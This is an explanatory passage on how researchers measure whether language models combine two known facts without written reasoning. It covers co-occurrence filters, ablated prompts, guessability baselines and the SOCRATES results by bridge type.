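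Comparing models' scores can be misleading when each model is scored only on questions whose facts it knows. In an invented example, model A knows the facts for 100 easy questions and gets 60 right. Model B also gets 60 of those right, but it knows the facts for 100 harder questions too, and gets 20 of them right. A scores 60% and B scores 40% (80 out of 200), even though they did equally well on the easy questions.

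Yang and colleagues therefore define comparative latent composability, which uses only the questions that qualify for every model in the comparison. Each model must know both facts, and the question must not be guessable or unusable for any of them:

comparative latent composability = (shared questions this model answers correctly) ÷ (all shared questions).

In the invented case, both models score 60%.

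A comparative score applies only to the group of models being compared, because adding another model can remove questions and change every model's score. The shared set of questions can also be much smaller than any one model's set, and it is skewed towards easy facts. When Yang and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same family, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, or 118 questions. This implies a shared set of about 1,760 questions, less than a third of the number that qualified for GPT-4o alone.

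Even on the same questions, one model may recall the facts more reliably than another. A larger model might recall Lennon every time, while a smaller one recalls him only sometimes but happened to do so when the researchers checked. Some of the larger model's advantage could then come from more reliable recall, and researchers can't tell how much if they test each fact only once.

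## How are memorised associations between question and answer removed?

A model can have learned both facts in a question and still reach the answer without using either. One example from Yang and colleagues asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to get from Johansson to 1984, and from 1984 to the United States. But Johansson is American, and many pages mention her and the United States together. A model that has learned this association only needs to recognise that the answer should be a country. This is a subject-object shortcut, and the knowledge filter doesn't stop it because the model may also have learned Johansson's birth year and who hosted the 1984 Games.

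Researchers deal with memorised associations mainly by using a co-occurrence filter, which removes a question if its head and answer entities appear together in training text. The filter depends on access to the training text and a reliable way of finding the entities in it, both of which are hard to get.

### How shared text teaches the answer

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more likely. If "United States" often follows "Scarlett Johansson" within a few sentences, her name starts to make "United States" more likely in any sentence that calls for a country, even if none of those texts mentions the Olympics.

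*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) estimated how strongly this affects single-hop facts in BERT and its relatives, an older family of models that fill in a blank in a sentence. Given "Barack Obama was born in" and a blank, a model might ignore "born" and choose Chicago, the place its training text most often mentions with Obama.

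The researchers estimated the effect of co-occurrence from existing text, because it was impractical to change how often two names appear together, retrain the model and see whether its answers changed. For each subject, they took the two objects that most often shared a sentence with it and compared them in the same incomplete sentence. They also wrote sentences that express a different relation. Apple appears with its Safari browser more often than Google does, so a model that relies on co-occurrence would favour Apple both for "Safari is a product of" and for "Safari was sold to".

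If an object appeared with the subject more often than any other object did, this raised BERT-base's chance of predicting it by an estimated 18.54 percentage points. The effect was 19.81 points for the larger BERT, but only 5.83 for a version of RoBERTa that the researchers trained on the same text. It was within half a point of zero for untrained models with random parameters and for a hypothetical model that always gives the correct answer, so the method does not seem to create the effect by itself. The effect also depended heavily on the relation, averaging 57.64 points for capitals and 1.93 for places of birth across 25 separately trained copies of BERT.

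These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both co-occurrence and the model's predictions, an assumption Elazar and colleagues acknowledge they cannot test. When the training text contained the exact completed sentence, BERT-base's predictions shifted by only 2.95 points, much less than they did when the two names shared sentences. So a filter probably has to look for the two names together in any wording, not just for sentences that state the composite fact.

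Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, looked for the same problem in questions with several hops. They took 3,000 questions from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing model editing, split equally between two, three and four hops. In more than two thirds of them, the head and answer entities appeared together somewhere in Wikipedia, in some cases over 10,000 times. For a question about the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO, "Twitter" and "United States of America" co-occurred 35,435 times, so a model hardly has to identify the CEO to answer. By contrast, for a question about the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country, the researchers found no text linking Rivers to the listed answer, Donald Trump.

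To see whether models use these associations, Ju and colleagues edited facts in two models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and LLaMA-2 (7 billion). For example, an edit might move the next Olympics from Japan to France. If the model gets every edited single-hop fact right but still names Asia as the host continent, they count this as a shortcut failure. They attribute about 20% of failures on multi-hop questions to shortcuts.

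In both models and with all three editing methods, shortcut failures were more common where the head and answer had co-occurred more than ten times. With one method, for example, LLaMA-2 had at least one such failure in 21.64% of all cases and 29.34% of those with frequent pairs. This would be expected if models learn the shortcut from text that mentions both the head and the answer, but there are other explanations. An edit might change the model's reply to a direct question without changing what it recalls partway through a longer one, in which case even a model that combines facts would still give the old answer. Frequent pairs also tend to involve famous entities, and edits to these succeeded more often, so the two groups differ in more than their exposure to shortcuts.

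The researchers also looked at individual neurons, the small computing units in each layer. They expected a model that combines facts to use many of the same neurons for the multi-hop question as for its single-hop questions. In GPT-J, the overlap was 3.41% for rarer pairs and 2.89% for pairs with more than ten co-occurrences. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and with so little overlap, it is hard to say what the measure captures.

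Switching off the neurons that contributed most to the multi-hop answers reduced shortcut failures in all six combinations of model and editing method, by 0.5 to 9.6 percentage points. But the share of cases with a correct answer rose by at most 2.7 points, and it fell in one combination. So the intervention often seems to have replaced the old answer with another wrong one, without getting the model to combine the facts.

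### The steps of the SOCRATES filter

SOCRATES, the test set from Yang and colleagues, applies the co-occurrence filter in stages.

1. **Choose relations that people rarely write about together.** A biography of an actor often gives her year of birth, but it would hardly ever add who hosted the Olympics that year. By contrast, an article about a song often names the performer and the performer's spouse.
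2. **Exclude cases with a direct relation between head and answer.** The Johansson question passes the first stage but fails here, because she is a citizen of the United States. The unusual question happened to lead to a country with which she has an ordinary connection.
3. **Search for the two entities in a large body of text.** Most developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers searched a proxy corpus, a collection of about 4.8 billion documents that stands in for it. They looked for every listed name of the head entity together with every listed name of the answer. If the head has four names and the answer has three, that makes 12 pairs to search for. A match means that the model might have seen the two entities together, so the question is dropped.

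The knowledge checks described earlier require the opposite for single-hop facts, whose entities must appear together at least once. Here is the full pattern for the question about the anthem of the country where Cambodia's Royal University of Law and Economics is based.

| Pair of entities | Must they appear together? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The university and Cambodia (e1 and e2) | Yes | The model needs a chance to learn the first fact |
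| Cambodia and "Nokor Reach" (e2 and e3) | Yes | The model needs a chance to learn the second fact |
| The university and "Nokor Reach" (e1 and e3) | No | The model should have no chance to learn the answer directly |

The positive requirement also guards against searches that wrongly find nothing. If the university's listed name were misspelled, the search would find no document that mentions it with the anthem, and the question would appear clean. But the search would also find no document that mentions the university with Cambodia, so the question would fail the positive requirement and be dropped.

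One alternative to searching billions of documents is to rely on unusual questions alone. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt attributes much of the earlier success on two-hop questions to memorisation and shortcuts, so his questions pair ages at death with atomic numbers (Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon). Few people have any other connection to the element that answers their question, and the method works even when the developer keeps the training data secret. But the researcher has to judge whether an association could have been memorised, whereas SOCRATES uses a search, and the Johansson example shows that an unusual question can have a familiar answer.

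The other approach is to keep the questions and calculate how well a model could do by association. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) does this for models that learned from a knowledge graph, a collection of entities and the relations between them. The researchers had the complete list of training facts, so they could count the two-hop questions whose head and answer also appeared together in a single-hop fact. They found 528 among 6,133 questions, which gave an association baseline of 8.6%. In a second set of 64,811 questions, the baseline was 8.7%. Both baselines are high estimates, because a head entity can be linked to several others and the model would still have to choose the right one. A model that scores well above 9% must therefore be using more than association.

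This kind of baseline is informative only if the head and answer co-occur for few of the questions. In test sets drawn from the real world, they may co-occur for most questions.

### The audit of Compositional Celebrities

Compositional Celebrities is the dataset that Ofir Press and colleagues used when they introduced the compositionality gap. Yang and colleagues checked its 8,693 questions for co-occurrence and found that the head and answer entities appeared together in 85.30% of them. That leaves 1,278 questions with no detected co-occurrence. (The paper prints the total as 1,728, but the numbers in the column add up to 1,278, which also fits the percentage. A total of 1,728 would mean that 80.1% of the questions had co-occurring entities.)

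Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is, so the original figures for GPT-3 were probably too low. The audit can't show by how much, because it records what appeared in text, and a model may not have learned or used every association in its training text.

Some of the matches are also accidental. The search flagged 100% of the questions that ask for the latitude of a celebrity's birthplace, rounded to a whole number. For example, the painter Frida Kahlo was born in Mexico, which lies at about 23 degrees north. Almost any long page about Kahlo will contain the number 23, perhaps in a date or a page reference, but a model can't learn Mexico's latitude from that. Other short answers, such as telephone calling codes, are likely to have the same problem. The 85.30% is therefore best read as the share of questions that fail a strict test, and the share with a usable association must be lower.

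### When the filter removes too much

Names can also produce accidental matches. Ju and colleagues report that "Fanta" and "Atlanta" co-occur 25,834 times in Wikipedia, which seems far too many for a soft drink and the city where its manufacturer is based. A search that accepts parts of words would also count "Fantasy" and "Fantastic", which could explain the number. Names with a second meaning can match by accident too. "Tesla" is also a car company and a unit of magnetic field strength, so even a strict search would probably find it alongside "radon" in a physics glossary that contains nothing about the inventor's age.

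Searching within smaller stretches of text reduces accidental matches. Elazar and colleagues counted names in the same sentence, and Ju and colleagues argued that a shared paragraph makes a direct connection highly plausible. But current models read thousands of tokens at a time and could learn an association between names several paragraphs apart. Another option is to tolerate a few matches. Ju and colleagues treated a pair as an evident shortcut only if it occurred more than ten times, but a model can sometimes memorise text it has seen fewer times. The stricter rule seems better for a test meant to exclude shortcuts, even though it removes some good questions.

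The filter also removes questions that a model could answer by properly combining facts. A travel guide might describe the Royal University of Law and Economics as a university in Cambodia and, two pages later, give the name of Cambodia's anthem. A model could learn both single-hop facts from the guide and combine them later. This might even be easier than combining facts from separate documents, since Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine invented facts that appeared in the same training document. The filter can't distinguish combining the two facts from a learned association between university and anthem, so it removes the question either way. SOCRATES therefore tests a narrower and probably harder ability, which is to combine facts that appeared in separate documents.

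Filtering leaves a smaller test set with a different mix of relation types, but it doesn't make correct answers on the remaining questions less trustworthy.

### What the search misses

Missed co-occurrences are more serious because they leave shortcuts in the test, which can raise a model's score. The filter can miss them in several ways.

- **Closed training data.** Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the full training data of their models. It may include licensed books, private collections and web pages that are missing from the proxy corpus.
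- **Other languages.** A page in Khmer could mention the university and the anthem together, and a search for their English names would not find it. Models can carry over some of what they learn in one language to another.
- **Unlisted names.** English texts also spell the anthem "Nokoreach". If the list contains only "Nokor Reach", the search will miss every page that uses the other spelling.
- **Synthetic training data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. This text can include practice questions with several hops, along with their answers, and nobody outside the company can search it.

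The search can also miss associations that do not depend on the full name. Elazar and colleagues give the example of guessing that the physicist Enrico Fermi was born in Rome because his name sounds Italian. A model could use the same clue to answer a question about the anthem of Fermi's country of birth, even if no document mentioned both Fermi and the anthem. This is partly why SOCRATES also drops questions when another model can guess the bridge country from the name of the person or university.

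Ju and colleagues point out that a model might also get from the head entity to the answer indirectly, through an entity other than the intended bridge. For example, the university's name might suggest the Khmer language, which might in turn suggest "Nokor Reach". Each link could come from a different document, so a search for documents that mention both the university and the anthem would not find them. It is debatable whether this should count as a shortcut, because the model has combined two pieces of information, but not the two facts that the question was meant to test.

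Missing a few memorised associations matters much more when scores are low. Suppose 1,000 questions pass all the filters and a model answers 80 correctly. Its latent composability is then 8%, about what GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved on SOCRATES. If the filters missed an association in 20 of the questions, and the model used it to answer all 20 correctly, the true score would be 60 out of 980, or 6.1%, nearly a quarter lower than measured. For a model that answered 800 questions correctly, removing the same 20 would lower the score only from 80% to 79.6%.

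### Two checks on the proxy corpus

Yang and colleagues therefore checked whether their results depended on associations that the proxy corpus had missed. They first added a filter based on Google Search, which covers far more of the web, to remove questions whose head and answer entities appeared together there. If many of the successes had come from co-occurrences that the corpus missed, latent composability should have dropped sharply.

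Scores fell by an average of about 3% in relative terms, so a score of 8% would become roughly 7.8%. This suggests that ordinary web pages missing from the proxy corpus had little effect on the scores, but the result covers only the five models that had at least 30 cases. With 30 cases, a single answer changes the score by more than three percentage points, so a modest effect on any one model could easily go unnoticed. A search engine also doesn't cover private or synthetic training data, and it will miss unlisted names for the same reason that the first search did.

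The second check used OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The full sequence of text on which OLMo trained is public, so the researchers could check what was in its training data. OLMo answered 13 of the 110 eligible cases correctly (12%). With so few cases, the uncertainty is large (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 19%). The score is also not directly comparable with GPT-4o's, because the two models had different eligible questions.

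This check covers all of OLMo's training text, including any synthetic data. The search relies on a list of names, so it could still miss unlisted spellings and text in other languages. OLMo's 13 successes are still harder to attribute to memorisation than those of a commercial model, whose training data the researchers could not search.

The training sequence can also be used to check when OLMo learned each answer. If OLMo combines facts, it should learn the two single-hop facts before it can answer the two-hop question. This was the order in 12 of the 13 successes, which is evidence against OLMo having memorised the composite answers before it knew the facts behind them. It is weaker evidence against an association learned late in training, because OLMo would probably have learned the single-hop facts first anyway. The entities in a single-hop fact appear together in the text, while the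 head and answer rarely or never do.

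## How are guessable answers detected?

A question can pass the co-occurrence filter and still be easy to guess. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen 2 72B who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year that Turid Balke, a Norwegian actress, was born. The model could recall that Balke was born in 1921 and that Albert Einstein won the 1921 prize, and it answered the two-hop question correctly. But when the researchers left Balke out and asked only who won the prize "in the year", the model still named Einstein. He is probably the most famous winner, so his name is a likely completion for almost any sentence about the prize. This is a relation-object shortcut, in which the model gives an answer that often follows the wording of the relation, regardless of the head entity (here, Balke).

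A name can also make an answer guessable, as Enrico Fermi's does. The word "Washington" suggests that the University of Washington is in the United States, so a model could name that country's anthem without having learned where the university is.

A search for training text that mentions the head entity's full name together with the answer can miss both shortcuts, because neither depends on such text. Researchers use ablated prompts to look for relation-object shortcuts, and SOCRATES has a separate filter for clues in names.

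### Two pairs of ablated prompts

Biran and colleagues use two prompts. "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the song, and "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out the first relation.

Yang and colleagues adopted this method for SOCRATES but removed the whole description of the bridge entity from the second prompt, so "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" would become "The spouse is". In their question about the Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year, one prompt begins "In the year the person was born" and the other just "In the year".

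| Prompt | Used by | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The spouse of the performer is" | Both | A name that often follows this combination of relations | Any association with the song |
| "The spouse of Imagine is" | Biran and colleagues | An association between the song and Ono | A common answer that the model gives only when the prompt mentions a performer |
| "The spouse is" | Yang and colleagues | A name that often follows "spouse" by itself | Any association with the song or with performers |

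None of the SOCRATES prompts keeps the head entity, so the test set relies on its co-occurrence filter to remove subject-object shortcuts. Yang and colleagues write that Biran and colleagues overlooked these shortcuts. That seems too harsh, since Biran and colleagues designed the prompt "The spouse of Imagine is" to find them. But the prompt measures only how a model responds to one odd sentence, so using it alone gives weaker protection than also searching the training text.

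The two SOCRATES prompts can give different results for the same question. Qwen 2 named Einstein when the prompt said only "In the year", but named another physicist, Arthur Ashkin, when it said "the birth year of the person". The pattern was reversed for a question about who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Mario Cuenca Sandoval was born (1975). The model correctly answered Jack Nicklaus to the full question. It also named Nicklaus when the prompt said "the person's birth year", but named Tiger Woods when it said only "In the year". After answering the full question, the model wrote that the year was 1966. Nicklaus won in both years, so the model may have used the wrong year and still given the right name.

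Biran and colleagues drop a question if the model answers either ablated prompt correctly, whereas Yang and colleagues drop it only if the model also answers the two-hop question correctly. The second rule lowers the score because it can remove only correct answers.

### How many questions the prompts remove

Biran and colleagues started with 82,020 two-hop questions. To build them, they chose bridge entities with many recorded facts in Wikidata, attached a fact on each side, and turned each pair of facts into a sentence with handwritten templates. They then ran the ablated prompts separately on six open models, so each model had its own filtered set.

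| Model | Questions left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 70,625 | 13.9% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 70,972 | 13.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 71,569 | 12.7% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 70,334 | 14.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 73,058 | 10.9% |
| Pythia 12B | 74,056 | 9.7% |

The prompts removed the most questions for LLaMA 3 70B, the largest model, and the fewest for the two Pythia models, which are older and probably learned fewer facts. A model can guess Yoko Ono's name only if it has learned about her. But size alone does not explain the differences, since the prompts removed fewer questions for the larger Pythia model than for the smaller one.

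The guessable questions that were removed made up only 10% to 14% of the total, but they could account for a large part of a model's correct answers if it gets only a fifth of all two-hop questions right. The counts do not show how many of the removed questions the models had answered correctly.

The prompts probably miss some guessable questions too. Biran and colleagues checked only the model's greedy answer. "The spouse of the performer is" contains no song title, so the model completes it the same way for every song. If it always names Yoko Ono, this prompt can remove only the questions whose answer is Yoko Ono. Suppose the model gives Ono a 30% chance and Linda McCartney 28%. The test would treat questions whose answer is McCartney as safe, although a slight hint from the song title could tip the model towards her name. Comparing the probability of the right answer with and without the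 head entity would be more sensitive than checking a single completion.

A model can also complete an unfinished sentence without addressing the intended question. When Yang and colleagues prompted Qwen 2 for the city that hosted the Eurovision Song Contest in "the person's year of birth", it wrote about the most popular place to be born in the UK. It completed a similar prompt about the Nobel Prize in Literature with the name of a university's "first professor of literature". Neither completion was a guess at a host city or a typical laureate, so these failures are weak evidence of whether the model could have guessed one.

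### When a model passes for a good reason

A model can answer an ablated prompt correctly without taking a shortcut. "The spouse of Imagine is" makes no sense literally, so a model might treat "Imagine" as referring to the person best known for the song, recall Lennon, and then recall his wife. It would have supplied the missing relation and combined two facts, which is the ability under test, but the filter would still drop the question.

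This kind of false alarm is most likely when the head entity suggests one obvious relation. It should be less likely for a question about the national anthem of the country where the actress Natalie Portman was born. She was born in Israel but grew up mainly in the United States, so a model that read only "The national anthem of Natalie Portman is" could reasonably answer with either country's anthem.

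SOCRATES avoids the problem by removing the head entity from both prompts. But it can still exclude a question when the model worked out the answer, if the model would also have guessed it. For example, Qwen 2 may have named Einstein by combining Balke's birth year with the 1921 prize. The ablated prompt shows only that it could have named him without doing so. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the excluded questions as ones where nobody can tell whether the model guessed.

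Researchers could learn more by changing the head entity instead of deleting it. For example, they could ask the same question about someone born in 1922, the year Niels Bohr won the prize. If the model names Bohr, its answer about Balke is less likely to have been a guess. They would need several such questions for each original question, and the model would have to know the facts in all of them.

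### Clues inside names

A prompt that omits the head entity can't be used to detect clues in that entity's name. SOCRATES therefore has a separate filter for questions whose first step leads from a university to its country or from a person to their country of birth. The researchers gave the name to two inexpensive models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and asked them to list the countries it suggested. The researchers dropped the question if either model listed the correct country.

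The instructions direct the models to likely clues. For a university, the models are asked whether the name contains a place or a word from a language spoken in particular countries. For a person, they are asked where someone with that first name, and someone with that surname, was probably born. The example in the instructions is the baseball player Shohei Ohtani. Natalie Portman and the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea, were among the cases that remained hard to guess.

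The filter is strict because the models can list several countries. A Spanish surname might lead them to list most of Latin America, which would remove many people whose names don't reveal their country of birth. The models may also recognise a famous person and answer from memory, despite the instruction to use only the name, in which case the filter removes a fact because it is well known, even though the name doesn't reveal it.

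The filter does not cover questions where the bridge is a year, a city or a university. A first name can suggest roughly when someone was born, although rarely the exact year. Newer models may also use clues that these two did not, so a question that passed in 2024 might not pass now.

### How often would a guess be right?

If a question has k equally common answers, a random guess is right 1/k of the time. That is 50% for a yes-or-no question, so Yang and colleagues left out questions that compare two things. They also avoided relations with few possible answers, such as a person's blood type.

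When some answers are more common than others, a model can do better by always giving the most common one. The score that this achieves is the majority-answer baseline:

majority-answer baseline = (questions with the most common answer) ÷ (all questions).

Suppose a test includes one person born in each year from 1960 to 1986 and asks who won the Masters Tournament in that person's birth year. Jack Nicklaus won six of those 27 tournaments, so a model that always answered "Jack Nicklaus" would score 6 ÷ 27, or 22%, without knowing anyone's birth year. For the Nobel Prize in Physics, always naming one winner would score only 1 ÷ 27, or 4%, because nobody won it twice in that period. SOCRATES contains 931 questions about the Masters, 13% of the total.

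Filtering with ablated prompts lowers this baseline but doesn't eliminate it. If the model answers "Jack Nicklaus" whenever the head entity is missing, Biran and colleagues' filter would remove the six questions about him. Arnold Palmer and Gary Player would then be the most common answers, with three wins each among the remaining 21 questions. Always answering "Arnold Palmer" would score 3 ÷ 21, or 14%.

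A model can also score above the baseline with only approximate information about the bridge. If it can narrow a person's birth year only to the 1960s, "Jack Nicklaus" is right for three of the ten possible years, or 30%. This answer uses some information about the person but doesn't combine the two facts that the question was meant to test. Researchers should therefore remove the guessable questions, then calculate a baseline for each question type and compare the model's score with it.

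### Earlier tests with missing input

In reading comprehension, where the prompt supplies the facts, researchers were already testing models with part of the input missing. Much of this work used HotpotQA, a dataset that gives the model two paragraphs containing the necessary facts and eight distractor paragraphs for each question.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine facts from different paragraphs. It scored 67 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 100, while the best system at the time scored about 70. When the researchers cut each question to five words starting from its question word, the model still scored 52. People scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when one of the two necessary paragraphs was missing.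 One question asked for the former name of an animal that a nature reserve was set up to protect. Only one of the ten paragraphs described an animal, so readers could answer without knowing anything about the reserve.

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tested a model on WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset, without showing it any of the documents. The model chose the right answer 59.7% of the time. Published systems that read the documents scored in the same range, from 56% to 64.8%. The options often revealed the answer. In a question about someone's employer, for instance, only one option was an organisation that could employ anyone.

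A third approach is to add text that makes the shortcut fail. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) found that a reader could answer 26 of 50 sampled HotpotQA questions by matching words, although each question linked two facts through a bridge. For example, one question was what a football federation had voted Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Only one paragraph mentioned such a vote, so a model could find "World's Best Goalkeeper" without identifying the father. The researchers added similarly worded paragraphs about other people, such as someone voted "World's Best Defender". The share of questions that a standard model answered exactly right then fell from 42% to 27%.

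The closest precedent for ablated prompts is *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), which made multi-hop questions by joining single-hop ones. For example, the second step of a question about who succeeded the first president of Namibia is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" To test a step like this, Trivedi and colleagues removed the name that the first step supplies and asked a trained model to answer from the paragraphs anyway. If it could, they discarded the pair of questions. The second SOCRATES prompt is similar because it also removes everything that identifies the bridge.

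They also use a simple calculation to explain why the last step matters so much. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it answers a question with k steps correctly with probability pᵏ. If it can answer the last step alone with probability r, it can skip the others, and r doesn't fall as the question gets longer. With p = 0.9 and four steps, working through every step succeeds 66% of the time, so a model with r = 0.7 does better by skipping to the last step.

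*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly names a founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF* without reading anything. This is a failure of the test in reading comprehension, but it might be a success in a test of implicit reasoning, where the facts are supposed to come from memory. To prevent answers from memory, the researchers replaced the entities in the supporting facts with invented ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B then got no exact matches from the question alone. That rules out memory as a source of the answers, but a model that sees the text could still use the type of answer as a clue.

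### Removing the evidence for each step

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's right answers depend on the evidence for each step. They take the questions that a model answers correctly with the full text, remove the evidence for one step at a time, and ask again. Their measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), is the share of removals that make the model fail, calculated for each question and then averaged over questions. If the model still answers correctly without the first of two facts but fails without the second, that question scores 50%.

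Deleting any text might confuse a model, so the researchers also removed irrelevant passages of similar length. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, and the table gives the average for the three. The last two datasets contain misleading chains of facts, added to block shortcuts.

| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, irrelevant text removed | Accuracy, one step's evidence removed |
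|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

Even MuSiQue, which filters out questions that a model can answer without the earlier step, has a BNR of only 27.4%. The filter used models that are several years old, and current models may use clues that those missed. Current models have also memorized far more facts. If the deleted paragraph stated that John Lennon performed "Imagine", a current model could recall that fact and combine it with the remaining paragraph about his marriage. A low BNR is therefore good evidence that the model did not need the deleted text, but the model may still have performed the earlier step from memory.

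Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to make memory and guessing less useful. They replaced the entities with invented ones, split some relations into several pieces of information, and added complete chains of facts leading to wrong answers. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript held in Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote one held in West Museum. Both museums are plausible answers to a question about the son's manuscript, so the model has to check which relative wrote which manuscript. The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly with the full text.

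In a smaller test on 73 questions, rewriting the correct chain with invented entities raised the average BNR from 23.3% to 57.9%, and adding the competing chains raised it to 91.3%. The first increase fits the idea that models had been filling in deleted facts from memory, although splitting up relations may also have contributed. The second suggests that, without competing chains, the models could often find the answer from partial evidence.

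Researchers can't apply this test directly to implicit reasoning, because they can't remove a fact from a model's parameters as cleanly as they can delete a paragraph. REALHOP also doesn't rule out written reasoning, and its long-document version ran the models at their highest reasoning setting. Tao and colleagues point out that BNR measures whether a model still answers correctly after evidence is removed, not whether the model used that step internally.

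## What do filtered tests on real facts find?

Under the SOCRATES filters, models from 2024 usually failed to combine two facts that they knew. Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on the 7,232 SOCRATES questions. Overall latent composability was 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for GPT-4o, two of the leading models at the time.

GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write its reasoning first, so most of its failures seem to come from having to combine the facts without writing. Misread questions or overly short lists of accepted names should have caused failures with written steps too. Unreliable recall can't explain much of the difference either, because the model still had to recall both facts from memory to write them down.

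Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. On the questions they shared, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4o mini. That lead is large compared with a score of 7.6%, so scale may matter a good deal in relative terms, but it is much smaller than the 85-point gap between GPT-4o's scores with and without written reasoning.

### Countries and years

The overall scores hide a very large difference between types of bridge entity.

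| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

Both models usually succeeded when the bridge was a country, as in the question about Cambodia's anthem, and almost always failed when it was a year, as in the question about the Nobel Prize in Turid Balke's birth year. Most of the questions have a year as the bridge, so the overall scores are close to the scores for those questions.

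The country result is fairly strong evidence that these models could combine facts internally, because the questions had passed the co-occurrence filter, the ablated prompts and the check for clues in names. Guessing would also be unlikely to produce a score above 80%. A reader who saw only the 8% average could easily conclude that the models couldn't combine facts internally at all.

### Why might countries be easier?

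The main reason is probably not that models recall birth years less reliably than countries. GPT-4o scored 92.8% with written reasoning, and years are the bridge in most of the questions, so it must have recalled the right year nearly every time.

Shortcuts that the filters missed could also raise the country scores, since a name often suggests a country but rarely an exact year. The extra check with Google Search barely lowered scores, which counts against this explanation, but that result is an average, and the country scores could have dropped more.

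A third explanation is that training text combines some kinds of facts more often than others. People often write about the capital or president of someone's home country, so a model can learn to go from a person to their country to a fact about that country. People rarely write about who won a Nobel Prize in the year an actress was born. The SOCRATES experiment did not test whether this explains the difference.

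An experiment with invented symbols makes it more plausible. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on many single-hop facts and on two-hop questions built from some of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already appeared in other two-hop questions, even if the first fact had only appeared alone. When the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training continued.

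Zhang and colleagues explain this by where in the model each lookup happens. For a single-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers mostly turn it into output. For a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, so the upper layers must do the second lookup, which they learn to do only through training on questions that combine facts. Running the same layers a second time substantially improved accuracy on the questions that had failed, as this explanation predicts.

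If large models work the same way, their ability to combine facts depends on how often training text uses a fact as the second step of a combination. Training text may use "the anthem of Cambodia" this way fairly often, and "the winner of the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics" very rarely. This explanation also fits the result in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, where models knew a person's friend and the friend's birthday but couldn't combine them. Neither experiment compares countries with years, though. A more direct test would count how often an open training corpus combines facts through each country and each year, then check whether the model does better on the frequent ones. For example, it should do better on questions that pass through France than through Chad.

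Years may also be hard because they are numbers. A model might represent 1921 and 1922 so similarly that it can't tell which laureate to choose, whereas it would rarely confuse Cambodia with Laos as badly. This can't be a permanent barrier, since most of the questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* pass through a number and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered more than half of the two-hop ones, but it could still have been a serious difficulty for the models of 2024. Models also show internal traces of the bridge more often for countries than for years, which helps locate the failure but doesn't explain why it happens.

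### How much does filtering lower the score?

Yang and colleagues also measured composability on an unfiltered set of questions with a similar mix of types, and it was about three times as high as on SOCRATES. Because both the questions and the scoring differed, this gap can't show that two thirds of the right answers on unfiltered questions come from shortcuts, or how much any one filter contributed.

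To separate the two changes, researchers would need all four combinations of questions and scoring. Here is an invented example in which two of the scores are known:

| | Original scoring | SOCRATES scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered questions | 24% | Not measured |
| SOCRATES questions | Not measured | 8% |

Nearly all of the drop would come from changing the questions if the missing score in the top row were 22%, and from changing the scoring if it were 10%.

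Even then, changing the questions would do more than remove shortcuts. Unfiltered questions are more likely to involve famous people and places, because famous names appear together more often. Models may also be better at properly combining facts about famous entities. So the threefold difference is a good reason to distrust scores on unfiltered questions, but only a rough guide to how much of such a score comes from shortcuts.

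### A wider comparison with fewer filters

Balesni and colleagues compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, which both came out in early 2025. Their text says 19 models, but their table lists 18. They left out reasoning models because it isn't always possible to stop them from writing out reasoning steps.

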